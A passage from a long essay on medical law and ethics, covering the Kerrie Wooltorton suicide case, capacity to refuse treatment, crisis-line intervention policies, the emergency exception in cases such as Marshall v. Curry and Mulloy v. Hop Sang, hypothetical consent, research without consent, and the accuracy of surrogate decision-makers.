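Her parents were convinced that she had been unable to make a reasoned decision. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, reports that they instructed solicitors to prepare a claim against the hospital, which replied that there were "categorically" no grounds for one. The case never went before a judge, and a coroner's view of the law does not bind other courts.

### Did she have capacity?

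Many psychiatrists thought that the doctors and the coroner had found capacity too readily, a criticism Anthony David, Matthew Hotopf and colleagues made in the BMJ in 2010. The dispute is mostly about one part of the capacity test, the ability to weigh information. Ayre, Owen and Moran, two of whom had worked on the BMJ article, argue in *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder* (2017) that the emotional turmoil typical of the disorder can make it very hard to use and weigh information, and that assessors often fail to recognise this. A patient in that state may be able to repeat everything the doctor has told her about a treatment and still be unable to give any weight to the prospect of feeling better. Her despair would then impair her capacity much as panic about the needle impaired Miss MB's.

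Doctors who responded to McLean's BMJ article *Live and let die* (2009) made a similar point about depression. One wrote that a depressed person may pass every stage of the test but give too much weight to bad news and too little to good, and so refuse treatment they would otherwise accept.

Others criticised how the hospital had reached its decision. A respondent who had obtained extracts from the coroner's summing-up found no reference in them to a psychiatric assessment. Another compared Wooltorton with C, the Broadmoor patient who refused to have his leg amputated. Psychiatrists had examined C at length, his illness was fairly stable, and the operation was no longer urgent by the time the judge ruled, none of which seemed to be true in Wooltorton's case.

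Several respondents asked why nobody had used the Mental Health Act. It allows doctors to treat a detained patient's mental disorder, including some of its physical consequences, without consent, even if the patient has capacity. This might have made it lawful to save her, but by making her capacity irrelevant. Lawyers have warned against detaining someone merely to gain this power.

The doctors' defenders can point to the legal presumption of capacity, which protected Wooltorton even though she would not explain herself. One respondent, a member of the campaign group Dignity in Dying, doubted that it would have been humane to start aggressive treatment while gathering opinions and then perhaps withdraw it. The respondent thought the time to act was earlier, because after nine episodes a tenth was foreseeable.

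In *Advanced directives and suicidal behaviour*, Benger (2010) replied to the BMJ articles that the maxim "if in doubt treat" is "not as easy as it sounds". Treating an awake, unwilling patient may mean holding her down or sedating her for hours, and doctors nearly always have some doubt about a patient in distress. In *Risk of suicide is insufficient warrant for coercive treatment for mental illness*, Callaghan, Ryan and Kerridge (2013) argue more broadly that a risk of suicide does not by itself justify forced psychiatric treatment.

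Some people still have capacity after a suicide attempt. Nowland and colleagues cite a study of emergency departments in which about 40% of patients who had harmed themselves could make their own decisions about treatment, and 30% of that group intended to refuse life-saving treatment. A finding of capacity can also do harm. In a survey of 211 current and former psychiatric patients in Britain, many described staff using it as a reason to deny them help they had asked for.

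The criticism of the hospital's procedure is therefore stronger than the claim that Wooltorton lacked capacity, which nobody can now establish. Her diagnosis and the fact that she had accepted treatment nine times before were good reasons to bring in a psychiatrist if there was time. But if she had refused to talk to the psychiatrist too, Heaton would have had almost the same evidence as before.

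### Holding on until the crisis passes

A soft paternalist can support treatment without proving that the patient lacks capacity. Unlike the man on Mill's bridge, a suicidal patient usually knows the danger, so the doctor has to find out whether she has a settled wish to die or is in a passing crisis. The case for treating her in the meantime is that such crises are often brief, that people in them often want both to die and to be helped, and that death cannot be undone.

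There is fairly good evidence that suicidal thoughts come and go. Nowland and colleagues mention studies that repeatedly asked people about their thoughts in daily life and found that suicidal thinking changed over hours and days. They add that people who survive an attempt tend to say they regret it, though not every attempt is impulsive.

The best-known evidence about what happens later comes from *Where Are They Now?* (1978), by the American researcher Richard Seiden. He traced 515 people whom police and others had stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. After more than 26 years on average, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. These figures contradict the belief Seiden was testing, that people stopped at the bridge will just kill themselves somewhere else.

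Seiden's findings do not show that restraint saved all of these people. He had no comparable group of people who had not been stopped, and those who let themselves be led away may have been less determined than those who died. He looked for deaths in official records, so he could have missed the deaths of people who had moved away. Survival decades later also does not show that a person was glad someone intervened.

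The danger also lasts longer than the crisis. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed a group of survivors for 37 years and found that suicides were still occurring almost four decades after the first attempt. It notes that researchers often estimate that 10 to 15% of survivors eventually die by suicide, with the highest risk in the first months and years. Most survivors will therefore not die by suicide, but a short delay does not make them safe, and they especially need care in the weeks after the attempt.

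Many doctors would take Wooltorton's call for an ambulance as a sign that part of her wanted to live. She had foreseen this and given a different explanation in her letter. Her doctors could not know whether that explanation was complete, but they could not ignore it either. Her call at least gave them a chance to talk to her. Two trainee psychiatrists who responded to McLean, Joseph El-Khoury and Nicholas Woodthorpe, wrote that in their experience "patience, negotiation and assertiveness" resolve most refusals after self-harm without forced treatment.

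Soft paternalism permits only a temporary intervention. The King's College patient went on refusing dialysis for weeks after her suicide attempt, which gave psychiatrists and a judge time to consider her reasons, whereas Wooltorton's doctors had only hours.

Her earlier admissions make the argument harder to apply. Each time she accepted treatment, she gave doctors some reason to think that her wish to die would pass again. But forced treatment on the tenth occasion would have been harder to describe as a pause to find out what she wanted. A hospital that restrains the same patient every time, without ever letting her answer count, is practising hard paternalism.

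### Gratitude afterwards

In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what became known as the "thank-you theory", which justifies involuntary treatment partly by the gratitude patients can be expected to feel when they recover.

Many patients detained for psychiatric treatment do not think a year later that their admission was right. Between 2003 and 2005, researchers identified 1,570 patients whom 22 English hospitals had detained under the Mental Health Act. About half (778) agreed to an interview in the first week, and 396 of them were interviewed again a year later. Of those 396, 40% rated their admission above 5 on a scale from 0, "entirely wrong", to 10, "entirely right". The researchers thought the figure might have been lower if they had reached everyone. Earlier studies had found figures from 33% to 81%.

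The study is only indirect evidence about suicidal patients. More than half of those interviewed a year later had schizophrenia or another psychosis, and doctors had recorded a risk to self as a reason for admission in only 27% of cases. Patients who had thought they were a danger to themselves were more likely to approve later, but the researchers no longer found this difference after adjusting for other factors. Patients who had been satisfied with their care in the first week were also more likely to approve, which suggests that later approval depends partly on how the staff behaved.

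A patient who thinks an involuntary admission was wrong may still have wanted help. Katsakou and colleagues (2011) interviewed patients about the reasons for their views. Those who objected to their admission said that something less coercive would have been enough. Others were ambivalent. They agreed that they had needed treatment and that the hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay might have done the same.

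Even if nearly every survivor were grateful, their gratitude would be weak evidence of consent, because a survey of survivors leaves out the people who died. Those who died by suicide after doctors had treated them may be the ones who would have gone on objecting. Some of those who died because nobody intervened might have been very glad of help.

Treatment may also change the person who judges it. A patient who has recovered from depression sees her earlier despair as a symptom, and she may be right. But medication, relief, her family's happiness and having gone on living have all influenced her opinion. If doctors could justify an intervention by the approval it produces, the interventions that were best at changing patients' minds would be the easiest to justify.

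A patient can also be glad of the result without thinking that the doctors had the right to bring it about, as Dax Cowart's case shows. Consent has to be given beforehand, so a patient who approves of her treatment a year later can forgive the doctors, but that doesn't mean she consented to what they did.

Later approval is better evidence about the patient's earlier state of mind. If a patient who has recovered says that she could think only of dying, this supports the view that she could not weigh the alternatives. In a 2009 study by Gareth Owen and colleagues at King's College London, reported by PsychiatryOnline, psychiatric patients who had regained capacity were more likely to approve of their treatment than those who had not. Their approval is more persuasive than that of patients who are still very ill. But assessors may judge that a patient has regained capacity partly because she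 accepts that she was ill, and a patient who accepts this will also tend to approve of having been treated.

### When a caller refuses help

Staff on a crisis line face the same decision with much less information. They cannot see the caller, look up her medical history or give treatment. If she refuses help, all they can do against her will is tell somebody where she might be.

In the United States, anyone can call, text or message the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at any hour. In Britain and Ireland, Samaritans answers calls on 116 123. Under the Lifeline's published policy, a counsellor asks directly about suicidal thoughts and tries to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe. They may arrange for a friend to come over, for a mobile crisis team to visit or for the counsellor to ring back the next day. The counsellor must prefer the least invasive option that will work. If an attempt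 is already under way, or the caller is in immediate danger and will not or cannot do anything to reduce it, the counsellor contacts the emergency services even without the caller's agreement. The dispatcher then tries to trace the phone, and the responders are often police officers.

After the 988 number opened in July 2022, the Lifeline said that fewer than 2% of its calls involved the emergency services, including calls where the caller agreed. The Lifeline receives millions of contacts a year, so even 1% would be tens of thousands of people. Counsellors overrule a refusal much more often when callers are in the greatest danger. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide*, studied 491 such calls to eight centres before the number changed. Counsellors reported sending help without the caller's cooperation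 in about a quarter of them. The study did not include the callers' own accounts, so it cannot show how many were really about to die or what they thought of the result.

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line that transgender people in the United States and Canada run for one another, will not call the emergency services unless the caller agrees. It argues that a visit from the police can be dangerous for trans people, particularly those who are not white. Officers may reveal to a caller's family that she is trans, and a hospital may place her on a ward for the wrong sex. The organisation also believes that people will speak less honestly about suicide, or not call at all, unless they are sure that nobody will send the police.

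The 988 Lifeline defends its policy mainly on the grounds that some callers will die if nobody comes, and that people who call a crisis line are usually still undecided about dying. This is the soft paternalist's argument, and it is strongest when a caller is already losing consciousness. Trans Lifeline's argument is mostly about consequences. It claims that even if intervention saves some callers, the threat of it drives away more people than it rescues, and that some of those the police reach are harmed as a result. People who never call do not appear in any crisis line's figures, so it is very hard to find out which policy saves more lives.

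The two policies also differ in what callers accept by calling. Someone who chooses Trans Lifeline because of its promise has a strong claim to have it kept. A caller to 988 may not know that a counsellor can send the police, and if so can hardly have agreed to it. 988 could partly meet this objection by telling callers this plainly at the start.

### How this differs from refusing blood

Mrs Malette could have died because of her refusal, and Wooltorton died because of hers. Ontario's judges protected Mrs Malette's decision, and the Norwich coroner thought English law protected Wooltorton's in the same way, but most people still feel that the cases are different.

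Mrs Malette wanted to live, whereas Wooltorton apparently wanted to die. One of the doctors who responded to McLean argued that the right to refuse treatment lets an illness take its course, but does not cover injuries that patients inflict on themselves in order to die. Nowland and colleagues found that legal writers drew a related distinction between advance refusals after a suicide attempt, which aim to end life, and those made in a terminal illness, which often aim to avoid prolonged suffering.

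But a patient's aim of dying cannot by itself justify overriding a refusal. Some of the writers whom Nowland and colleagues reviewed pointed out that many suicidal people also want above all to stop suffering. The judge in the King's College case upheld a refusal motivated partly by a wish to complete a suicide attempt. And if doctors could override the refusal of anyone who aimed to die, patients would have good reason to hide that aim, and doctors would have to decide which dying patients had acceptable motives.

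Capacity explains more of the difference. Despair can interfere with a person's ability to weigh the future, whereas a Jehovah's Witness's belief about blood usually leaves that ability intact. A recent suicide attempt is therefore a good reason to examine a patient's capacity closely, but a Jehovah's Witness's beliefs are not. Yet some patients are found to have capacity after an attempt, and many doctors would still hesitate to let them die.

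Doubt about whether the refusal will last best explains this hesitation. A patient may pass the capacity test and want something different a few days later. Mr Lindholm had refused blood for about four years, whereas Wooltorton had written her letter three days before she reached the hospital. Justice Robins would have let a doctor doubt a Witness's card if its owner had recently accepted a transfusion, and Wooltorton had accepted the treatment she later refused up to nine times in a year.

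A religious patient's refusal is not always more stable than a suicidal patient's. Someone who joined a strict faith last week, during a breakdown, might be less settled in refusing blood than someone who has calmly wished to die for twenty years is in refusing treatment. Doctors would have more reason to doubt the convert's refusal, even though the convert wants to live. A wish to die is still evidence that a refusal may not be settled, because it is so often a symptom that treatment can relieve.

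English law does not require a competent refusal to have lasted any set time. Adding such a rule for every patient would be dangerous, since people are entitled to change their minds about surgery in an afternoon. After a suicide attempt, though, a patient is likely enough to change her mind, and losing the chance to do so is serious enough, to justify treating her if her capacity is in real doubt and asking her again when the crisis has passed. If she still refuses further treatment then, and can explain why, her doctors would have much less reason to overrule her.

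## An unconscious patient who has left no instructions

Most people who reach hospital unconscious have left no instructions like Kerrie Wooltorton's letter or Mrs Malette's card. Staff treat them at once, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them, although operating on someone without their consent is ordinarily battery. The emergency exception makes the treatment lawful. Lawyers largely agree on when the exception applies but not on what justifies it, and philosophers have asked how an agreement that the patient never made could justify anything.

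### What the law requires

In Mrs Malette's case the Ontario Court of Appeal took its account of the exception from Prosser and Keeton, an American textbook on torts, the civil wrongs that include battery. The book gives three conditions:

1. The patient is unconscious or unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for the patient is available.
2. It reasonably appears that waiting for valid consent would expose the patient to a risk of death or serious injury that prompt action would avoid.
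3. A reasonable person would consent in the circumstances, and this patient probably would too.

The Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, addresses the same situation in section 892D. An emergency must make it necessary, or apparently necessary, to act before the helper can get consent from the person or from someone who can give it for them. The helper must be acting to prevent harm to that person and must have no reason to believe that the person would decline if given the chance.

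The third condition in Prosser and Keeton's textbook is that the patient would probably consent, whereas the Restatement requires that the doctor have no reason to believe he would refuse. Suppose a doctor finds a neighbour unconscious and knows that he has avoided hospitals all his life, so that he is about as likely to refuse surgery as to accept it. The textbook's condition is not met, but under the Restatement the doctor may operate unless the man's habits are a reason to believe he would refuse. Justice Robins quoted the textbook but applied the Restatement's version to Dr Shulman. The two tests give the same result when the patient is a stranger, because the doctor knows only that most people want to live.

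Neither version limits how dangerous the treatment itself may be. *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American decision on informed consent, does so by requiring that the harm from not treating the patient be imminent and outweigh any harm the treatment threatens. Under the decision, doctors should also try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

American states define an emergency differently. According to LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, the narrowest definition requires a threat to "life or limb", and many states also count a threat of serious permanent injury. No state would object to basic first aid, such as stopping acute bleeding before anyone knows what the patient wants.

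### Three operations

A patient named Marshall went into hospital in Nova Scotia for a hernia operation. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the surgeon found during the operation that Marshall's left testicle was severely damaged and decided he had to remove it to treat the hernia. Marshall sued because he had never agreed to the removal. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), the court dismissed his claim because the surgeon had found a problem that neither man expected and had acted to protect Marshall's health and possibly his life.

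Marshall was unconscious and had given no instructions about the testicle, so the second condition is the difficult one. He could have decided for himself as soon as he woke up. To rely on the exception, the surgeon needed to show that stopping would have been dangerous, not just inconvenient. A second operation would have meant a second anaesthetic, which helps the surgeon's case, but "possibly his life" is not a strong claim of urgency. *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, a Florida decision from 1957, describes a rule some courts had adopted, under which a surgeon may extend an operation to deal with an unexpected condition if leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. That rule is generous to surgeons, since almost any diseased tissue endangers health if left long enough.

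Hop Sang, who had badly injured his hand in a car accident in Alberta, had given his surgeon instructions. He asked Dr Mulloy to repair the hand but not to amputate it, because he wanted his own doctor in another city to treat it too. Quimbee's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* reports that he repeated this in the operating room. Mulloy answered that he would act on what he found once Hop Sang was under the anaesthetic. Hop Sang, who did not speak English well and probably did not understand, said nothing. Mulloy then decided that he could not save the hand and amputated it. Two other doctors agreed with him, and he did the operation properly.

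Mulloy sued for his fee and lost. In 1935 the judges held that he had committed a battery, and they awarded Hop Sang what Past Paper Hero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* calls modest damages, since the accident had caused most of his financial loss. Both surgeons were probably right about the medicine, and both patients were unconscious when the surgeon decided. But Hop Sang had already considered losing his hand and said no, while Marshall had not considered losing a testicle. If Hop Sang had not understood Mulloy's last remark, his silence after it could not withdraw his refusal.

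The third patient, Craig Miller, was awake and shouting. On 12 February 1987 he spent the afternoon and evening drinking and was then a passenger in a car that another vehicle hit. He had cuts to his face, a bruised rib and a blood-alcohol level of 0.233%, more than twice Rhode Island's legal limit for drivers at the time. The doctors wanted to make a small cut in his abdomen, wash it out with fluid and check the fluid for blood. By his account in *Miller v. Rhode Island Hosp* (Supreme Court of Rhode Island, 1993), he told them not to and tried to get up. They called a security guard, strapped him down and anaesthetised him, and he woke with a three-inch cut in his stomach. His fiancée had told a doctor that she could not consent for him, and had telephoned his sister, who arrived within ten minutes.

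A jury awarded Miller $10,000 for battery and $100 in punitive damages. The trial judge had not let the jurors hear the hospital's medical witnesses on whether there was an emergency or how drink had affected Miller's judgment. In his view, a sane adult who gets drunk makes bad choices but remains legally competent. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial, holding that intoxication sometimes removes the capacity to decide about treatment. The new jury would have to decide whether Miller could reasonably understand his condition, the procedure, and the risks of having or not having it. The court left open whether the hospital had used the emergency exception appropriately, although LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes the judges as finding that it had.

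The hospital's evidence was stronger on urgency than on capacity. Its doctors testified that very drunk people cannot sense pain accurately, so an injured man may feel well while he bleeds internally, and his blood pressure may then collapse. This is a good reason to suspect an emergency, but it does not show that Miller was unable to decide. A doctor could have told him that he might be badly hurt without feeling it, and then checked whether he understood. Instead, the hospital had a standing policy of performing the procedure without consent on injured patients whose blood-alcohol level was above 0.10% and whose accident was of a kind likely to cause internal injuries. A high blood-alcohol level is a reason to examine a patient's capacity carefully, but it cannot determine the result of that examination.

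If Miller did lack capacity, his "no" was not a competent refusal, and the third condition would have required the doctors to consider what he would have said sober. Few sober people would refuse a small cut that might reveal a fatal injury. Hospitals also have a practical reason to examine drunk patients who refuse. LSU Law points out that if staff let a very drunk patient leave unexamined and he died, his family would probably sue them for failing to restrain him.

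### Implied consent or necessity?

Justice Robins preferred to explain the exception by necessity, but many American writers appeal to implied consent, as LSU Law does.

Australian Emergency Law, a legal blog, calls it a historical error to treat an unconscious patient as having consented. A patient who holds out an arm for a vaccination consents by doing so, but a man lying unconscious in the road has done nothing that could express agreement. In *Marshall v. Curry*, Chief Justice Chisholm had similarly thought it better to leave consent out of the matter than to invent it, and he based his decision on the surgeon's duty to save life and preserve health.

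The fullest statement of the alternative comes from a 1989 English case. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman with a serious mental disability, known as F, although she could not consent and English law gave nobody else the power to consent for her. Lord Goff relied on necessity, a principle that excuses acts which would otherwise be wrongs, such as dragging a man out of the path of a car. It applies only when it is impracticable to communicate with the person being helped, and the helper must do what a reasonable person would do in the best interests of the person being helped. Nobody may step in when someone more suitable is available and willing, or when the person is known to object and is capable of forming that wish rationally. Lord Goff wrote that emergencies often create a necessity, but that the principle is not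 limited to them.

The choice between these explanations matters most for people who will never be able to consent. A carer washes a man with severe dementia every morning. There is no emergency, and it would be strange to say he has implied his agreement, but the carer does him no wrong. Necessity also covers a stranger who takes a lost child by the hand and walks her to a police station.

The justification for emergency treatment also matters for patients who refuse, because an argument from necessity could be used to override their refusal. In *Consent to Medical Care*, a study for the Law Reform Commission of Canada, Somerville (1979) describes how John Fleming, who wrote a leading textbook on torts, changed his reasoning between two editions. Fleming first justified emergency treatment without consent by arguing that the law values the preservation of life above the inviolability of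 the body. He accepted that this argument might also justify treating people against their wishes in order to save them. In the later edition he appealed instead to the medical profession's humanitarian duty, and he called it "extremely doubtful" that the law would let a doctor override a competent adult. Somerville also describes a French writer, Kornprobst, who held that each person's health is a social good and that doctors have a "right to cure" which lets them act without consent.

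Implied consent cannot justify treating someone who has clearly refused, because nobody can infer a yes from a clear no. Necessity alone could justify it, and Lord Goff avoided that result only by adding a separate rule that necessity gives way to the person's known wishes. Necessity therefore explains better than implied consent why a helper may touch someone who has said nothing, but it still depends on the idea of consent to explain why the helper must stop when the person has refused.

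Australian Emergency Law acknowledges that the choice of explanation makes little practical difference for most people most of the time. A first-aider at the roadside would do the same things on either view, but the choice matters more when doctors know something about the patient. If the exception rests on implied consent, evidence that she would have refused an operation is central to whether the exception applies. If it rests on her best interests, the same evidence is one consideration among several, and its weight depends on how the law defines best interests.

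### Two objections to hypothetical consent

All these rules give some weight to what the patient would have said. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) asks why that should matter. He begins with an unconscious woman who needs a blood transfusion and would have agreed to it if awake. He sets out two objections to treating her hypothetical consent as a reason that makes the transfusion permissible.

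One objection, which DeGrazia and Millum also make, is that a patient who would have consented still has not consented, because consenting means exercising a power and she has not exercised it. Enoch compares this to a thirsty person learning that there would have been water under other circumstances, which does not relieve the thirst. Similarly, an athlete who would have won a race if things had gone differently does not get the medal.

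The other objection grants that the woman's hypothetical consent is real enough as a fact about her, but holds that it makes no contribution. She would have agreed for reasons. She wants to go on living, she is afraid of death, and there are people and projects that she cares about. Those reasons seem sufficient for giving her the blood. Enoch puts this as a numbered argument, which runs as follows when applied to her case:

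1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of her hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

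Enoch accepts the first four steps of the argument but denies that the fifth follows. He uses solubility as an analogy. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, and several different structures can make a substance soluble. The best explanation of the substance's effect in the body may be that it is soluble, because any of those structures would have had the same effect. Solubility is therefore still relevant, even though it depends on physical facts.

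The patient might likewise have agreed to the transfusion out of fear, love of life, a sense of duty to her family, trust in doctors or a wish to finish a paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases but not where she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reasons. The doctor does not have to share those reasons or think them good.

This reply works best when the imagined condition is modest, such as being awake or knowing that a bridge is unsafe, and much less well when the condition is being rational. If we ask what a citizen would accept if he were rational, we are already asking what good reasons there are for accepting it, and his own will has almost no bearing on the answer.

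### What you care about and who decides

Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent was never given by asking why real consent matters. Imagined water is useless because we want water for drinking. But if some purposes of real consent can be met without anyone actually consenting, hypothetical consent may be enough for those purposes.

Enoch imagines several patients who need blood. A Christian Scientist refuses it because of religious commitments that are central to her life. Another patient refuses because he is terrified of needles, a fear he regards as foreign to him and would gladly lose. Enoch then supposes that each is unconscious and has said nothing, but would have refused if awake. He thinks that doctors may give blood to the man with the phobia. He is unsure whether they may give it to the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that doing so is morally worse.

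Enoch explains this difference by how deep each refusal goes. The Christian Scientist does not want the blood, and she also wants to be someone who does not want it, so giving it to her attacks part of who she is. The man's fear conflicts with what he cares about, and once he is unconscious nobody has to hold him down. Predicting what each patient would have said cannot explain the difference, since both would have said no. Asking what they would say if they were rational, or how they will feel later, does not help either, because we can suppose that both would have agreed if rational and that both will be pleased.

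On this view, real consent protects two things that people usually call autonomy. Enoch calls them nonalienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. Schwan's example of Hugo and the sandwich separated much the same pair. In Enoch's own example, his daughter, worried about his health, will not pass him the salt even when he insists. She disregards his sovereignty over what he eats, though none of his deep commitments depends on salty food.

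Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because a doctor who knows what the patient cares about can treat her accordingly while she is unconscious, but it cannot serve sovereignty. When a decision is hers to make and she has made it, it does not matter that she would have decided otherwise in other conditions. If she has not made it, a correct guess about what she would choose does not mean that she has chosen. This is why Enoch thinks "she would have agreed if she had been thinking clearly" could never justify sex with someone who had said no. For a similar reason, he rejects the idea that a government can be legitimate just because its subjects would consent to it if they were rational.

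Critics may reply that only the patient's deep commitments now matter, which makes hypothetical consent irrelevant again. Enoch answers that the two ideas are closely connected. He also describes another patient, a sincere but weak-willed Christian Scientist who would have begged for blood at the last moment. Doctors should treat him like a steadfast believer if only commitments count, and like anyone else if only his predicted answer counts. Enoch thinks neither verdict is right and concludes that both considerations matter. He admits, though, that his intuitions about the case are not clear, so the case supports his conclusion only weakly.

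The distinction explains the legal conditions. Enoch says that sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way when a patient is unconscious. This needs qualifying, because Hop Sang was unconscious too, and his final say about his hand still counted. A patient like the woman in the emergency room has made no decision and cannot make one before it is too late, which is the second condition of the emergency exception. If she will wake in an hour and the treatment can wait, the doctor has to wait and ask, even if he is nearly certain of her answer, because otherwise he takes a decision that she could have made herself.

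The man with the phobia is a harder case for the law, because his doctors may know that he would refuse if he woke up. Read literally, both Prosser and Keeton and the Restatement then forbid the transfusion that Enoch would allow. English judges might avoid the problem by finding, as they did with Miss MB, that his panic would deprive him of capacity, so his predicted refusal would not be competent. But some people who hate needles keep their capacity, and their refusal binds a doctor, so it would be awkward if the doctor could avoid it by waiting for them to lose consciousness.

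None of this gives a doctor much guidance when the patient is a complete stranger, because the doctor doesn't know her deep commitments. The doctor can sometimes learn more from relatives or, in some recent proposals, from statistical models of what similar patients choose.

### Preventing harm and giving benefits

Suppose most people would happily accept a broken arm in exchange for a much better memory. May a surgeon break an unconscious man's arm to improve his memory that much?

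In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save them from a greater harm, such as death. She thought it wrong to break the arm to give them a "pure benefit", such as an exceptional memory or extra intelligence, even if it left them better off overall. By a pure benefit she meant a good that does not also remove or prevent a harm. She used the contrast to argue that having children is morally more troubling than people assume, since parents impose the burdens of life on someone who was in no danger before.

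Urgency does not seem to fully explain the contrast, even though the surgeon could wait and ask and the rescuer cannot. If the memory treatment worked only during the next ten minutes, most people would still not want a surgeon to go ahead. Predicted consent alone cannot explain the contrast either, because we have supposed that the man would probably agree.

Enoch's distinction may help. Death or serious injury would usually wreck whatever a person cares about, so a rescuer can act on the person's behalf without knowing much about them. A better memory might not suit the life someone wants to lead, and a person who goes without it has lost nothing. The surgeon would have to judge which improvements are worth an injury, and people want to make that kind of judgment for themselves. Shiffrin's contrast is less convincing in borderline cases. It is hard to say whether restoring the sight of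 someone blind from birth prevents a harm or gives a benefit, and preventing a very small harm hardly seems to justify an injury that an enormous benefit could not.

The emergency exception covers only treatment that prevents harm. The Restatement says so expressly, and Prosser and Keeton require a risk of death or serious injury. A surgeon repairing a patient's hernia cannot rely on the exception to remove a harmless but ugly scar as well, even if the patient is delighted. Lord Goff's principle is wider, since it covers a person's "well-being" and allowed F's sterilisation. Its supporters could call that operation harm prevention too, as her doctors thought that a pregnancy would be disastrous for her. But if preventing harm includes operating on a healthy woman because she might become pregnant, the limit depends on who is describing the harm. Presumed consent is best supported when the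 helper causes a smaller injury to prevent a larger one that is about to happen. Gentle everyday care, such as washing, needs less justification because it injures nobody.

### Research without consent

Doctors need to know which drugs work for patients whose hearts have stopped or whose seizures will not stop, but these patients cannot consent to join a trial. Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed researchers to enrol them without consent. This extends the presumption of consent further than ordinary treatment does, because a patient who would agree to treatment would not necessarily agree to have it chosen at random, partly for the benefit of future patients.

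The regulation's conditions are meant to keep each trial close to a rescue. An ethics board must find, with the agreement of a doctor who is not involved in the study, that the patients' lives are in danger and that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Taking part must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, and the risks must be reasonable given their condition. The researchers must have no way to get consent in time, no way to identify likely patients beforehand, and no other practicable way to carry out the study.

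Because the patient cannot consent, the researchers must also consult the communities where they will run the trial, announce it publicly beforehand and publish its results. An independent committee monitors the data. While the treatment could still work, the researchers must try to reach a legal representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and either may then withdraw the patient.

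A public meeting cannot waive the rights of someone who was not there, so consultation is not consent. It can reveal objections the researchers had not thought of, and it gives people a chance to refuse in advance. Some trials have offered bracelets that record a refusal, as Mrs Malette's card did, but they work only for people who have heard of the trial and make the effort to get one.

The regulation is at its least troubling in a trial of drugs for prolonged seizures, which Jaideep Kapur and colleagues reported in 2019. The trial enrolled 384 children and adults whose seizures had continued after the usual first drug, all in American emergency departments. Each patient received one of three further drugs, chosen at random. Within an hour the seizures had stopped and the patient was more alert in 47% of those given levetiracetam, 45% of those given fosphenytoin and 46% of those given valproate.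 Doctors already used all three drugs and did not know which was best, so patients gave up very little by being assigned one at random instead of having the doctor on duty choose. Most of them would probably have agreed to take part.

Consent was much harder to presume in an earlier trial of PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute. Ambulance crews, who had no real blood available, gave it to bleeding patients on the way to hospital. Critics objected that some patients kept receiving it for up to twelve hours after their injury, even though the hospital had blood. The substitute might have been their best chance in the ambulance, but in the hospital they were forgoing a proven treatment to help answer a scientific question. A patient's wish to survive is not evidence that they would agree to that.

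Neal Dickert, an American doctor who studies consent, and his colleagues interviewed patients and relatives from trials of seizure and head injury treatments that had enrolled people under the regulation. Most were glad to have been included, but a minority objected to being enrolled without consent. These answers are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the gratitude of psychiatric patients, because people who died could not take part and relatives spoke for some of those who were too ill. Even a few objections from survivors carry particular weight here, because researchers cannot tell a patient they enrolled in a trial that they acted only for her sake, as doctors can tell a patient who resents an ordinary emergency operation.

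## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Once an emergency has passed, someone else has to decide for a patient who still cannot speak and left no instructions. Doctors usually ask the family for a substituted judgment, meaning the decision the patient would have made. Most American states direct doctors to a designated surrogate or the next of kin. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) describes much the same role for relatives in Germany. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want it to continue.

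At least one side must be wrong about S, and such mistakes are common. Researchers measure them by describing an imaginary illness, such as a coma after a stroke, to a patient who can still decide. They ask whether the patient would want treatment, and separately ask a relative or other surrogate to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 of these studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already talked to them about treatment.

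Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving cognitive impairment, reports median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. (One of its studies, of 50 pairs, did find that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were much more accurate, so the evidence on talking beforehand is mixed.) *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want CPR, and others could answer that they had no idea. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

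Relatives who misjudge what a patient would choose usually do care about the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

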